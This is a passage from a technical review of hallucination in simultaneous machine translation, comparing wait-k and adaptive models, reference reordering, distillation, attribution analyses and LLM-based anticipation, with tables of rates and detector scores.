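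| Study and languages | Words counted | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 | Full source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, German–English | No link to a word already read | 31.3% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues, Chinese–English | No link to a word already read | 34.0% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, Chinese–English | No link at all | 8.4% | 7.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% | – |
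| Yu and colleagues, Chinese–English | No link at all | 7.6% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 5.1% | – |
| Yu and colleagues, German–English | No link at all | 6.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, German–English | No link at all | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | – |

In every row, the rate falls as the delay grows, so the studies all find that reading more of the source reduces unsupported text. They report different amounts of it, partly because Zhong and colleagues use the prefix-based rate, which counts correct anticipations as errors, while the others use HR, which does not.

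The definitions can't explain the whole gap. The two rates are the same when a model reads the entire source before writing, because no words are left unread. Yet Zhong and colleagues' full-sentence rate of 11.5% is more than ten times the rate Wang and colleagues measured at k = 9, where the model sometimes had less of the source. The rest of the difference must come from the alignment software and the models.

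Chen and colleagues used IBM Model 1, which links each target word to its best match in the source, or to no source word if that looks more probable. Zhong and colleagues used a neural aligner that links two words only when they resemble each other closely enough, so it probably leaves more free paraphrases unlinked. Their German–English models were also weaker, trained on 160,000 sentence pairs from talks, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 4.5 million pairs.

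Withheld source words cannot have caused the full-sentence rate, so it serves as a baseline. Subtracting it leaves 19.8 percentage points at k = 1 and 3.7 at k = 9 for German–English, and 14.5 and 1.3 for Chinese–English. The subtraction is rough because a wait-k model may use more or fewer function words than a full-sentence model, but a rate of 31% clearly doesn't mean that the model invented 31% of its words.

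Much of what remains seems to come from word order. Wang and colleagues measured how many words in German–English reference translations appear before a wait-k model would have read the source words they translate. The share was 30.4% at k = 1, 8.5% at k = 5 and 3.3% at k = 9. In Zhong and colleagues' figures, the excess over the floor is 19.8, 7.1 and 3.7 points at the same delays. The two studies used different texts, so the near match at the longer delays may be partly chance. But the excess shrinks about as fast as it would if most of it were anticipation. The prefix-based rate does not measure how much of that anticipation was correct.

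Chen and colleagues don't report the rate when the model has the full source sentence, so we can't subtract that baseline from their figures. The small drop from 8.4% to 5.8% suggests that the baseline accounts for most of both figures.

### Counting by hand

Yu and colleagues also read samples of 100 Chinese–English translations and counted the sentences that contained a hallucination. They put the rate at about 20% for simultaneous models and 3% for a full-sentence model trained on the same data. The figure for simultaneous models is an average, and their rate varied greatly with delay.

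| k | Translations with a hallucination, counted by hand | Words with no link (HR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 26% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 5.9% |
| 7 | 14% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 14% | 5.1% |

Between k = 1 and k = 9, the hand count fell by almost three quarters, but HR fell by only a third. At k = 9, a 25-word translation had on average more than one unlinked word, yet 86 of the 100 translations contained no hallucination. Most unlinked words at long delays must therefore be harmless, and HR greatly understates how much waiting reduces hallucination.

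The hand count has weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues don't report how well the judges agreed, and they count a sentence with one invented adjective the same as one with an invented event. With 100 sentences, chance could move a result of 14% by about seven points either way, and the true rate for the full-sentence model could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Neither uncertainty is large enough to explain the gap between 3% and 52%.

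Yu and colleagues also tested an *adaptive* model, which decides at each step whether to read another source word or write. In the hand count, it did no better than wait-k. When it lagged the speaker by 2.6 words on average, 39% of its translations contained a hallucination, compared with 26% for a wait-k model with a lag of 3.0 words. At lags of about nine words, both were at 14%. The adaptive model learned when to write by training on the same reordered translations as the wait-k model, so it may also have learned to guess.

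In one example, the adaptive model translated a Chinese sentence in which the speaker expected a decision from a council. It began writing before it read the word for "decision" and produced "early start of the debate". To reduce such errors, Yu and colleagues trained each simultaneous model alongside a full-sentence model and rewarded the simultaneous model for imitating the full-sentence model's word probabilities and internal representations. The retrained adaptive model waited for the word for "decision" and translated the sentence correctly.

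This training reduced hallucinations under wait-1 from 52% to 34% of translations and under wait-9 from 14% to 10%. At the adaptive model's fastest setting, the rate fell from 39% to 10%, but the lag also grew from 2.6 words to 7.6. The original model had a rate of 17% when it lagged by 7.4 words, so the improvement at similar delay was about seven points, and the rest came from waiting longer.

### Word order in the training data

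If reordered reference translations teach models to guess, models trained on sentence pairs with similar word order should guess less. Liu and colleagues tested this with an English–Chinese and a German–English training set. For each sentence pair, they calculated how far ahead of the corresponding source words the target words appeared on average. They used this measure to divide each set into four equal groups, from the most similar word order to the least, and trained one wait-5 model and one full-sentence model on each group.

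Both the wait-5 and full-sentence models lost BLEU as the word orders diverged, but the wait-5 models lost more, and their hallucination rate rose steeply. The full-sentence models are an important control because sorting by distance probably also puts long sentences and badly matched pairs in the last group, and these would lower any model's score. The additional loss for wait-5 suggests that forced guessing also reduces translation quality. The evidence on hallucination is weaker because Liu and colleagues measured it only for the wait-5 models.

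Based on this finding, they gave less weight in training to target words to which the model assigned low probability given the source words read so far, and to sentence pairs with a lot of reordering. BLEU rose by up to two points at short delays, and the hallucination rate was lower than that of wait-k models with the same lag.

Chen and colleagues kept the source sentences but generated new translations of them. Their wait-k model had learned from references like the one that opens with "the two countries will", and inserted "the two countries" into a sentence about surgery. To make references that follow the source more closely, they had a full-sentence model translate the training sentences under the wait-k schedule. They added either all of the new translations to the original ones or only the 40% that scored highest against the originals. After training with the better 40%, the model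 translated the surgery sentence in the Chinese order and without the inserted phrase: "295 minutes later, the operation was a complete success."

In Chinese–English translation under wait-1, the filtered references lowered HR from 8.4% to 5.9% and raised BLEU from 29.7 to 32.3. Under wait-9, HR fell only from 5.8% to 5.3%. We would expect this smaller drop if the references work by removing forced guesses, because longer delays force fewer of them. In Japanese–English, using all the new references reduced HR more than using only the best 40%, but improved BLEU less. Some of the unfiltered references were evidently poor translations, although nearly all their words had a link to the source.

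To avoid such poor references, Wang and colleagues used a full-sentence model that, at each step, proposes several ways to continue the translation from the source prefix, scores them against the whole source, and keeps the best. Training on the resulting references reduced HR from 3.1% to 2.2% under wait-1 and from 1.8% to 1.2% under wait-3.

They also give examples from an adaptive system. In one, a Chinese speaker says that from the speaker's own perspective, and from "our" present one, it is time. The system trained on the original references wrote "it's a good idea to look at it from my point of view", which adds a "good idea" that is not in the source and omits the speaker's point that it is time. The system trained on the rewritten references correctly ended its translation with "it is time".

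Part of the benefit may come from more regular wording rather than from word order. Wang and colleagues also trained on ordinary machine translations of the same sentences, produced from the full source, and this lowered HR at k = 3 from 1.8% to 1.5%. Machine translations reorder less than human ones, but their wording is also more regular, which makes them easier to learn from. None of these experiments changes the word order of the reference translations while keeping their wording the same.

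Guo, Zhang and Feng (2023) argue in *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Tailored Reference* that Chen and colleagues' references can also differ so much from the human translations that they limit how good the trained model can become. As a compromise, they train a small additional network to edit each human reference, rewarding it for staying close to both the original reference and a translation produced under test-time wait-k. In German–English, this lowered the share of anticipated words in the references from 28.2% to 19.8% for wait-1, but only from 8.7% to 8.3% for wait-3. Models trained on the edited references had a lower HR.

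As evidence of quality, Guo and colleagues compare both kinds of reference with the human originals. Their edited references score between 80 and 92 BLEU, while translations produced under test-time wait-k score between 22 and 27. This is an odd test for text that is meant to change the original word order. A faithful translation such as "China's west has many big mountains" would score badly against "there are many big mountains in western china". The high scores mainly show that the network changed little.

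Word order affects evaluation as well as training. Wang and colleagues paid two professional interpreters to retranslate 500 German test sentences, following the German order as far as good English allowed. When scored against these translations, the models trained on rewritten references beat the ordinary models by a wider margin than on the standard test. A model that avoids guessing by choosing a different word order loses points on a standard test set.

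### Does a full-sentence model hallucinate under wait-k?

Chen and colleagues used test-time wait-k to write training references because they thought a model not trained to anticipate was unlikely to hallucinate. Ma and colleagues had described the same method's output as nonsense. Three researchers co-wrote both papers, so neither group is likely to have overlooked the other's results.

The examples in Ma and colleagues' paper suggest that the two papers mostly describe different faults. For the sentence about the missing Saudi reporter, the full-sentence model under wait-3 wrote "the us authorities have disappeared from saudi reporters". The model had already read the Chinese word for "missing" and translated it as "disappeared", but attached it to the wrong people. By Chen and colleagues' definition, "disappeared" is not a hallucination, although it could mislead a reader more than many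 invented words would.

For the English sentence about the fire, the full-sentence model kept the English order. Its Chinese translation sounds odd and leaves out two phrases, but it includes "since the founding of new China", where the prefix-trained model had guessed "in recent years". Ma and colleagues say the translation contains no prediction errors. That is slightly generous, since the translation begins with the Chinese word for "because", which has no basis in the English.

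Another of their examples is harder to reconcile with the view of Chen and colleagues. The Chinese reads "Jiang Zemin to Bush president come-to China visit express warm welcome". The full-sentence model produced "jiang zemin meets president bush in china 's bid to visit china", though the source mentions neither a meeting nor a bid. It had read only "Jiang Zemin to Bush president" when it wrote "meets". At the same point, the prefix-trained model correctly wrote "expressed". Both models had to supply an English verb before the Chinese one arrived, and the full-sentence model chose one that often appears between the names of two leaders. A model that has to write early can therefore invent a word even if it was not trained to anticipate.

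Chen and colleagues also used the method under easier conditions than live translation. Their full-sentence model translated sentences from its own training data. It could compare several candidate translations before choosing one, which a system that must commit to its output can't do for words it has already shown. The filter then removed the worst 60%. References made this way can be good enough to train on even if the same model writes nonsense for an unfamiliar sentence.

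Wang and colleagues tried the method on German test sentences, again with several candidates. Translations scored 21.4 BLEU under wait-1, compared with 33.2 when the model had the complete source. Checking the candidates against the full sentence raised the wait-1 score to 25.4. So the candidates often included a better continuation that the model did not select for lack of context, but BLEU doesn't show whether that continuation would have prevented an invention or only a clumsy phrase.

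Researchers have also run language models under test-time wait-k. In *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on complete sentences and ran it under wait-k. They argue that training on complete sentences makes it harder for a model to learn to translate incomplete input. They compared the tuned Llama model with their own system, EAST, which decides when to write. EAST was trained on sentences that GPT-4 had divided into meaningful chunks and translated one chunk at a time.

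Fu and colleagues illustrate the effect of a fixed schedule with the headline "Avalanche at Washington state ski resort kills 1, traps 5". A system that read four words at a time committed to "Washington state's avalanche" before it reached "ski resort", whereas EAST waited for those two words. The first translation scored 42 BLEU and EAST's scored 72. The early phrase is awkward but not invented, so a low score under a fixed schedule does not necessarily mean that the model hallucinated.

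A direct test would give a full-sentence model and a wait-k model the same design and training data, run both at the same k, and have people label the unsupported words in each output. Chen and colleagues report HR only for models trained on prefixes, and Ma and colleagues' human ratings also cover only those models. The "meets" example shows that a full-sentence model invents some words under wait-k, but without that comparison, it could still invent fewer than a prefix-trained model does.

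## What happens inside the model

In one of the examples above, a full-sentence model had read only "Jiang Zemin to Bush president" when it wrote "jiang zemin meets". The word "meets" may have come from the Chinese, where the names of two leaders stand close together, or from the English already written, since "jiang zemin" at the start of a news sentence makes "meets" fairly likely by itself. The second possibility fits a common explanation of hallucination, in which the decoder stops using the source and continues its own text. The output alone doesn't show where the word came from, so researchers have examined the calculations that produce it.

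### Dividing a prediction between source and target

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, divided each prediction between the source sentence and the translation so far. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes the score that the network gave to its preferred next word and traces it backwards, one layer at a time. Each artificial neuron hands its share of the score to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how strongly each one raised its value. Leaving out a constant term, the rule is

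Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₘ zₘⱼ⁺

Here Rⱼ is the share that neuron j holds, zᵢⱼ is the signal that neuron i sent to it, and the plus sign means that negative signals count as zero. A neuron with a share of 0.6 that received signals of 3, 1 and −2 passes back 0.45, 0.15 and 0. At the input, the shares of all the source words and earlier target words add up to 1.

In an English–French model trained on a million sentence pairs, the source's share shrank as the translation grew. Voita and colleagues expected this, because near the end of a sentence a model is less uncertain about which source words to use and has more French to stay consistent with. The share dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token, so stopping depended more on the French than choosing an ordinary word did. If the same holds for source prefixes, it would help to explain why a full-sentence model carries on after *yo animo a todo*,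 since the Spanish output is visibly unfinished and would have an unusually strong influence on whether the model stops.

The end marker contributed more than any other source token. This may be why Chen, Li and colleagues' model tended to stop early, since it received the marker after every source prefix.

Voita and colleagues then replaced the translation so far with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share fell at every position, even when the unrelated text was a single token. It fell less in a model trained on its own scored translations, the method that Wang and Sennrich used to counter exposure bias. In a separate comparison, the source's share was larger in models trained on more data.

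*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALTI+, a method that can explain single predictions, whereas Voita and colleagues had reported averages. ALTI+ treats each layer's output as a sum of vectors (lists of numbers), one from each input. The closer an input's vector is to the total, the larger its contribution. The method multiplies the contributions along each path through the network, then adds up the paths to find each source and target word's share in the prediction. It leaves out the final step, which turns the numbers into word probabilities, so it can't explain why a model preferred *mundo* to *ustedes*.

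Ferrando and colleagues tried to provoke hallucinations in a German–English model by inserting an unknown-word token into the translation as the model wrote it. They selected the sentences whose BLEU score fell from at least 20 to at most 3, and found that the model had made little use of the source while translating them.

Both experiments altered the target text. A model that has to continue a sentence about something else can't follow both that sentence and the source, so a low source share is unsurprising. The experiments show what happens after a translation has gone wrong, but they don't explain the first wrong word.

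### The source's share in other hallucinations

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) altered only the English source, by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a random token at the start. They collected 2,200 cases in which this changed an acceptable Chinese translation almost completely. The source's share of the influence on the output was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the good translations.

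The difference lay in which source words mattered. A hallucinating model drew on a few words, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, and kept drawing on the same ones from one target word to the next. In a good translation, the important source words change as the translation advances. Xu and colleagues trained a tiny classifier on these patterns and tested it on hallucinations that occurred without any interference. It scored an AUC of 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese. (AUC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation, so 50 is guesswork.)

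These patterns would be harder to use on a source prefix, because a model given only the first four words of a sentence has to draw on those words for every prediction, right or wrong.

Low source share identifies some natural hallucinations. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) applied ALTI+ to the German–English translations that professionals had labelled for Guerreiro and colleagues. ALTI+ reached an AUC of 98.7 for fully detached hallucinations, compared with 93.5 for sequence probability. For all hallucinations together, the scores were much closer, at 84.9 for ALTI+ and 83.0 for sequence probability.

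Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging explains the difference, because their score is the mean source share over all the words of a translation. An entirely invented sentence has a low mean. In *yo animo a todo el mundo*, four of the six words translate something the speaker said or follow from Spanish grammar, and they would keep the mean high even if the share for *el mundo* were low.

In large language models, how well low source share predicts hallucinations depends on the model. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave two seven-billion-parameter models five sample translations before each sentence. In Tower, a version of Llama 2 further trained on translation data, low source share predicted fully detached hallucinations well (AUC 97.3 for German–English and 88.7 for English–Russian). In the original Llama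 2, it was barely better than chance (AUC 52.3 for English–Russian). Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of a sample translation, which means it was drawing on another text in the prompt instead of the source, while Llama 2's usually were not copies. The two models may have produced unrelated text for different reasons, only some of which source share detects.

### Reliance on the target in wait-k models

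All of these studies gave the model a complete sentence. Zhong and colleagues made a similar measurement on wait-k models, using a simpler method. They switched off one input word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the next target word changed:

R(yₜ, w) = P(yₜ | all available words) − P(yₜ | the same words with w switched off)

Source-side relevance is the largest change, in either direction, that any single source word causes, and target-side relevance is the largest change that any earlier target word causes. The ratio of target-side to source-side relevance is above 1 when the most influential word is in the translation.

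Suppose a model has read "I encourage all of", has written *yo animo a todo el*, and gives *mundo* a probability of 0.90 as the next word (all numbers are invented). Switching off "all" lowers this to 0.85, and no other source word lowers it more. Switching off *el* lowers it to 0.30. The ratio of the drop from the Spanish word to the drop from the English word is 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12. For *animo*, switching off "encourage" might lower the probability by 0.70 and switching off *yo* by 0.60, a ratio of 0.86.

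Words clustered at high ratios when they had no link to the part of the source read so far, while the other words were more common at ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. The pattern also appeared in 100 Chinese–English translations linked by hand, so it doesn't depend on the alignment software.

Some of the unlinked words may be correct function words such as "in", which would have a high ratio even in a perfect translation because the surrounding English largely determines them. But function words can't explain the whole pattern, because the hallucination rate rose more steeply with the ratio when k was small. Function words are about as common at one delay as at another, so the extra unlinked words at short delays must also tend to have high ratios.

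Even then, a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using its inputs badly. The ideal predictor also relies on *nuestros* when it writes *miembros*. When the source prefix contains nothing about the next word, any sensible predictor has to rely on the target text. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a model that makes too little use of the source from one whose source prefix has nothing useful left.

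The German–English models in this study were also trained on little data, and the comparison by Voita and colleagues suggests that models trained on more data would rely more on the source.

### Less certain than the text looks

Greedy decoding picks the most probable word whether its probability is 0.95 or 0.35, so a guess looks the same as a translation in the output. In Zhong and colleagues' German–English wait-1 model, the unlinked words had a lower average probability than the others. The same was true at longer delays, and the unlinked words also had higher entropy.

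| k | Probability, unlinked words | Probability, other words | Entropy, unlinked words | Entropy, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 3.53 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 2.81 | 1.97 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 2.48 | 1.92 |

Missing source words are probably not the only reason for the gap in probability. A full-sentence model's rate of unlinked words is about three quarters of the rate at k = 9, yet a gap of 0.11 remains there. Function words and free phrasing are often harder to predict because a translator has several acceptable choices. Some of the 0.21 gap at k = 1 probably has the same cause.

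The wait-1 model gave the unlinked words hardly higher probabilities in sentences it had trained on, averaging 0.41. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these words are difficult to memorise. A simpler explanation, based on the theory, is that many training sentences begin with the same word and continue differently, so the one word the model has read doesn't identify the sentence.

Liu and colleagues, who built the CBSiMT system, show how a translated word's probability changes when the model reads the corresponding source word. They gave a full-sentence English–Chinese model longer and longer source prefixes. At each length, they recorded the probability of every word in the human translation, given the correct words before it. In their example, after reading three English words, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese for "even". The probability of the next word, the Chinese for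 "cellphone", stayed extremely low until the model read "cellphone" in English.

One new source word changed the decoder's prediction, which is evidence that the decoder uses the source. But the matrix contains only the probabilities of correct words, so it doesn't show what the model would have written in place of "cellphone" or how confident it would have been. The model could give *ustedes* a low probability and still give *el* a high one.

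Liu and colleagues used the same idea to decide when to write. Their system writes its preferred word if the probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise reads another source word. The threshold falls as the system lags further behind:

threshold = 0.9 × (1 − (l / l_max)^δ)

where l is the number of source words read minus the number of target words written, and δ sets how patient the system is. With l_max = 9 and δ = 2, the system demands a probability of 0.8 at a lag of three words and 0.5 at six, and at nine it writes whatever it has. This can hold back the first word of a guess, but not later words that the guess has made near certain. Liu and colleagues changed the training as well, so the lower hallucination rate of their system doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

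Studies of complete sentences disagree about how useful a translation's probability is for detecting hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues found it the best detector that needs no reference translation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it did no better than chance, with an AUC of 37.7 for German–English and 49.8 for English–Chinese. The test material may explain the difference. Guerreiro and colleagues used sentences from the same collection as the training data, while Xu and colleagues used legal texts and talks, which were unlike their models' training data. Xu and colleagues noticed that faithful translations with rare words could get low probabilities and that hallucinations made of common words could get high ones. A live captioning service would probably face the same problem, since its speakers may talk about anything.

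### The encoder, attention and two kinds of knowledge

Yu and colleagues looked for the fault in separate parts of the model. They compared five simultaneous Chinese–English models with a full-sentence model. They classed a simultaneous model's translation as a hallucination sample if more than 20% of its words had no link to the source. Judging by the averages, about one in five wait-k translations fell into this group.

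One test of the encoder measures how much of the Chinese sentence its output preserves. Researchers trained a new decoder to rebuild the sentence from the numbers produced by a trained translation model's encoder. If the rebuilt sentence matches the original, the encoder has kept the information.

The test of the decoder uses attention weights, which set how much of each source word's encoding the decoder mixes in when it chooses a target word. Yu and colleagues took the highest weight each source word received, scaled these weights to add up to 1, and measured how much they vary. High variation means that a few source words dominate.

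Two further scores are meant to separate knowledge of good English from knowledge of how to translate. The fluency score is the log probability that a language model trained on the same data assigns to the translation model's output. The faithfulness score is the log probability that the translation model assigns to the human reference. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Measure | Wait-k, hallucination samples | Wait-k, other samples | Full-sentence model, all samples |
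|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the rebuilt Chinese | 81.92 | 95.05 | 96.03 |
| Unevenness of attention (thousandths) | 9.97 | 6.50 | 5.67 |
| Fluency | −167.6 | −131.4 | −150.0 |
| Faithfulness | −215.1 | −80.7 | −86.7 |

The other four simultaneous models show the same pattern. Yu and colleagues conclude that simultaneous models have learned enough about fluency but too little about faithfulness, and that hallucination is associated with inaccurate encodings and uneven attention.

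The sorting makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Sentences with rare names or unusual phrasing are harder to encode, translate and align, so they would tend to end up in the hallucination group whatever caused the errors. Running the full-sentence model on the same two groups would help check this, but Yu and colleagues report only its overall average. Difficulty does seem to matter, because the wait-k model got a better faithfulness score on the samples without hallucination than the full-sentence model got on all samples. Reading less of the source can't make a model better at translating, so these sentences must have been easier than average.

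Length could also distort the scores, because the formula for log probability, as printed, sums over all the words and so penalises long sentences. But length can't be the whole explanation, because it should affect fluency and faithfulness by a similar factor. In the hallucination group, fluency is only about 1.3 times worse, while faithfulness is about 2.7 times worse.

The "faithfulness" score measures less than its name implies. Even an ideal predictor would give the reference translation about China's mountains a low probability, because it would have to predict "there" before seeing enough of the source. A model that favors an equally faithful translation in the Chinese word order would also give the reference a low probability. A low score may therefore reflect missing source words or a reference with a different word order, rather than a gap in what the model has learned.

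This problem affects the encoder test less because the test doesn't use the reference. In one example, a Chinese sentence gives the order in which 80 countries entered a stadium, with South Korea 22nd and North Korea 23rd. The rebuilt sentence left out North Korea, and the translation made South Korea "the twenty-second and the 23rd place to compete". This looks like a loss in the encoder, although the encoding also held information that the new decoder failed to recover, since the translation contains "23rd" and the rebuilt sentence doesn't.

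Attention weights need even more caution. Ferrando and colleagues found that decoders often put heavy attention on the source's end marker when they are drawing on the target text. The marker's encoding contains very little information, so attending to it is a way of ignoring the source. When Xu and colleagues built their hallucination classifier from attention weights instead of relevance, its AUC fell from above 90 to about 70. Uneven attention may therefore mean that a model is relying too much on a few source words, or that it is using hardly any.

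### Adding noise to the target text

If relying too much on the target text causes hallucination, reducing that reliance should make hallucination less frequent. Zhong and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the correct preceding target words in training with words the model had predicted. The trained models relied less on the target and more on the source, but under wait-1 the German–English hallucination rate fell only from 31.28% to 30.85%.

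The original rate was 19.8 points higher than that of a full-sentence model, and the noise removed about 0.4 of those points. Under wait-9 the rate fell more, from 15.21% to 13.84%. In the opposite direction, English to German, it fell by about one point at both delays. In Chinese–English, the rate hardly changed under wait-1 and rose from 20.73% to 23.50% under wait-9.

If neglect of the source were the main problem under wait-1, we would expect the largest improvement there, since that is where hallucination rose most steeply with the ratio. The German–English result suggests otherwise, which makes sense if relying on the source helps only when it contains the answer. However, the noise was a mild treatment, and a stronger one might help more. Zhong and colleagues also found that the noise made hallucinated words with a high ratio rarer but those with a low ratio more common.

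### Imitating a model that has read everything

Yu and colleagues train a simultaneous model to imitate a full-sentence model, which is a form of *distillation*. In the hand count of Chinese–English translations, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points for wait-k models and by about 14 for the adaptive model. Much of the adaptive model's improvement came from waiting longer.

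The wait-k result is easier to interpret because the schedule fixes the delay. At k = 5, the models with and without distillation both lagged by 4.96 words on average, but distillation reduced the hallucinated share from 20% to 14%. Distillation gives the model no additional source words when it translates, so the improvement must come from better use of the words it has. Some of the ordinary wait-k model's hallucinations were therefore avoidable with the same input. Withholding words still had an effect after distillation, since the distilled models hallucinated far more often under wait-1 than under wait-9.

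To see which part of the imitation mattered, Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time. Without imitation of the encoder, the rebuilt Chinese got worse. Without imitation of the decoder's internal representations, attention became less even. In each case the hallucination rate rose by a few tenths of a percentage point, so no single part accounts for the benefit. More even attention is evidently not enough to prevent hallucination. When they removed only the imitation of word probabilities, attention became more even in both models they tested, yet the hallucination rate rose from 5.40% to 5.79% in a wait-k model and from 4.29% to 4.56% in the adaptive one.

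## Large language models, live services and human interpreters

Most of the translation models described so far learned only from pairs of sentences. A large language model has also learned from vast amounts of ordinary text, so it should be better at guessing how a speaker will finish a sentence. Its fabrications could be rarer as a result, but also more plausible.

### Voting on possible endings

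*Anticipating Future with Large Language Model for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (Ouyang, Hrinchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Translation by Anticipating Future (TAF). A language model, usually Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, writes ten possible continuations of the source prefix, each up to ten tokens long. A full-sentence translation model then proposes the next target token for each extended source. If the share of proposals that agree reaches a threshold, the system writes that token. Otherwise, it reads more of the source.

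One of their examples is the partial English sentence "companies that fail to adapt may find themselves". The next character in the Chinese translation is the same, meaning "fall", whether the sentence continues with "left behind" or "falling behind", but it is different if the sentence continues with "out of business". If these were the only three predictions, two thirds would agree, so the system would write the character at a threshold of 60% and wait at 70%.

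TAF approximates the theory's sum over possible endings, using ten samples instead of the true probabilities. With the invented figures for "I encourage all of" and a threshold of 60%, it would usually write *todos*, which fits 85% of the endings. It would then wait, because only 45% lead to *ustedes*. The predicted continuations often break off mid-sentence too, so the translation model may still invent an ending. But the system uses only the next token, and the invented ending would come later, after the translated continuation.

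At a delay of about three words, TAF scored up to 5 BLEU higher on English–Chinese news than SM2, a strong prefix-trained model from 2024. It also beat SM2 from Chinese into English, but the two scored about the same from German into English. The delay is measured in source words read and excludes computing time. With a small translation model on one graphics card, each step took 0.07 seconds without the predictions and 1.07 seconds with them, about the time a speaker takes to say two or three words. Using more than four continuations brought little benefit, so a version limited to four should need less computing and work nearly as well.

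Ouyang and colleagues also compared 100 English–Chinese translations made with and without the predictions. One translation can count in several rows of the table.

| Effect of the predictions | Translations affected | Change in COMET | Change in delay, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct prediction let the system write earlier | 44 | +10.6 | −0.45 |
| A wrong prediction still let it write earlier | 53 | +5.4 | −1.05 |
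| The system avoided a hallucination | 39 | +24.4 | +0.29 |
| The system added a hallucination | 28 | −7.0 | −0.31 |
| All 100 translations | 100 | +6.8 | −0.25 |

The predictions removed hallucinations from more translations than they added them to, but 28 in 100 is still a lot. The changes in COMET scores suggest the removed hallucinations did more damage than the added ones, although other differences between the translations also affect these scores.

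In one case, the system had received only the English words "Their study, which will be published in". Without predictions of how the sentence would continue, it wrote that the research report "contains October 2008", which has no basis in the English. When it was given ten predicted continuations, they named different journals and issues, so it translated the words it had and waited for the name.

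Agreement among the predictions doesn't prevent errors when they share a mistake, or part of one. In one example, a sentence about a solar disturbance had reached "September", and the actual date was September 27. With the predictions, the system wrote the Chinese for "September 1". Ouyang and colleagues blame bias in the language model. The printed predictions don't all give the same date, but five of the ten give one that begins with the digit 1 (the 10th, 11th or 15th). The system votes on one token at a time, so it can settle on a first digit even when the predictions don't agree on the whole number.

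Predictions can also agree because the language model has learned the relevant fact in training. For a sentence about the strategic partnership between India and France, all ten continuations gave 1998 as the year it began, and the system wrote "1998" before it had received that part of the source. The year was correct, but if the speaker had given a different one, the system would probably still have written 1998.

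Earlier sentences from the same document made the predictions more useful, reducing the delay by half a word to one word at similar quality. This held even on test data from 2023, which is less likely to be in Llama 2's training data. If the earlier sentences are about heart health, "reduce the risk of" will probably be followed by "heart disease", which would not be clear from the current sentence alone.

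### Additions to complete sentences

When a language model writes the translation itself, it may add text even if it has the whole source sentence. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied such additions at the translation company Language Weaver. They call them "overgenerations" and divide them into four categories. Two of these, oscillatory and detached, are close to those of Guerreiro and colleagues, except that detached output now includes refusals, such as an apology for not translating a swear word. The other two cover output that does contain a translation:

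- *Partially detached* output contains a translation and a chunk of other text, such as "Translation into Italian:".
- *Minimally detached* output is largely correct but has a few plausible extra words.

*El mundo* would belong in the last category. In an example from Vasileva and Sim, an English sentence says that the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatens world peace, and the Dutch translation names the country as North Korea. The English sentence is complete, but it comes from a longer text that presumably identified the country. If that country was not North Korea, the translation attributes the threat to the wrong one.

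Vasileva and Sim tested two detectors. One is a quality-estimation model that they trained further on artificial additions. The other uses word alignment to flag any translation with at least two consecutive words that link to nothing in the source. The table shows four of their seven test sets.

| Test set | Translations with additions | Quality model, precision / recall | Alignment check, precision / recall |
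|---|---|---|---|
| Public data from a 2024 translation contest | 54 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Errors found while correcting translations | 22 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Examples from product development | 239 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Small additions, English–Italian | 22 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |

The good results on the contest data come from an easy test, which contrasts some of the worst translations with ones that had perfect scores. The last row is more relevant to fabricated continuations. The quality model found only four of the 22 small additions. The alignment check found 17, but it also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked as having additions. Some of these were alignment errors, such as when the Italian used three words, *avranno a disposizione*, for "get". The check also misses single added words, such as the "breathtaking" that one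 translation added to a view of the sea.

Some additions help the reader. Newer models, for example, expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and turned "A&E" into the Italian for "emergency room". Human translators do this too, and Vasileva and Sim argue that a detector should not count it as an error. They do not establish how often models do it. Only three of the 59 false alarms were helpful explanations in the strict sense, and the clearest examples come from other translations that nobody had fully labelled.

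Whether an added word is correct or invented can depend on the rest of the text, as with "North Korea". One model translated "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's shop was around the corner", which Vasileva and Sim consider correct. The English sentence alone would also fit a bar or a friend's flat.

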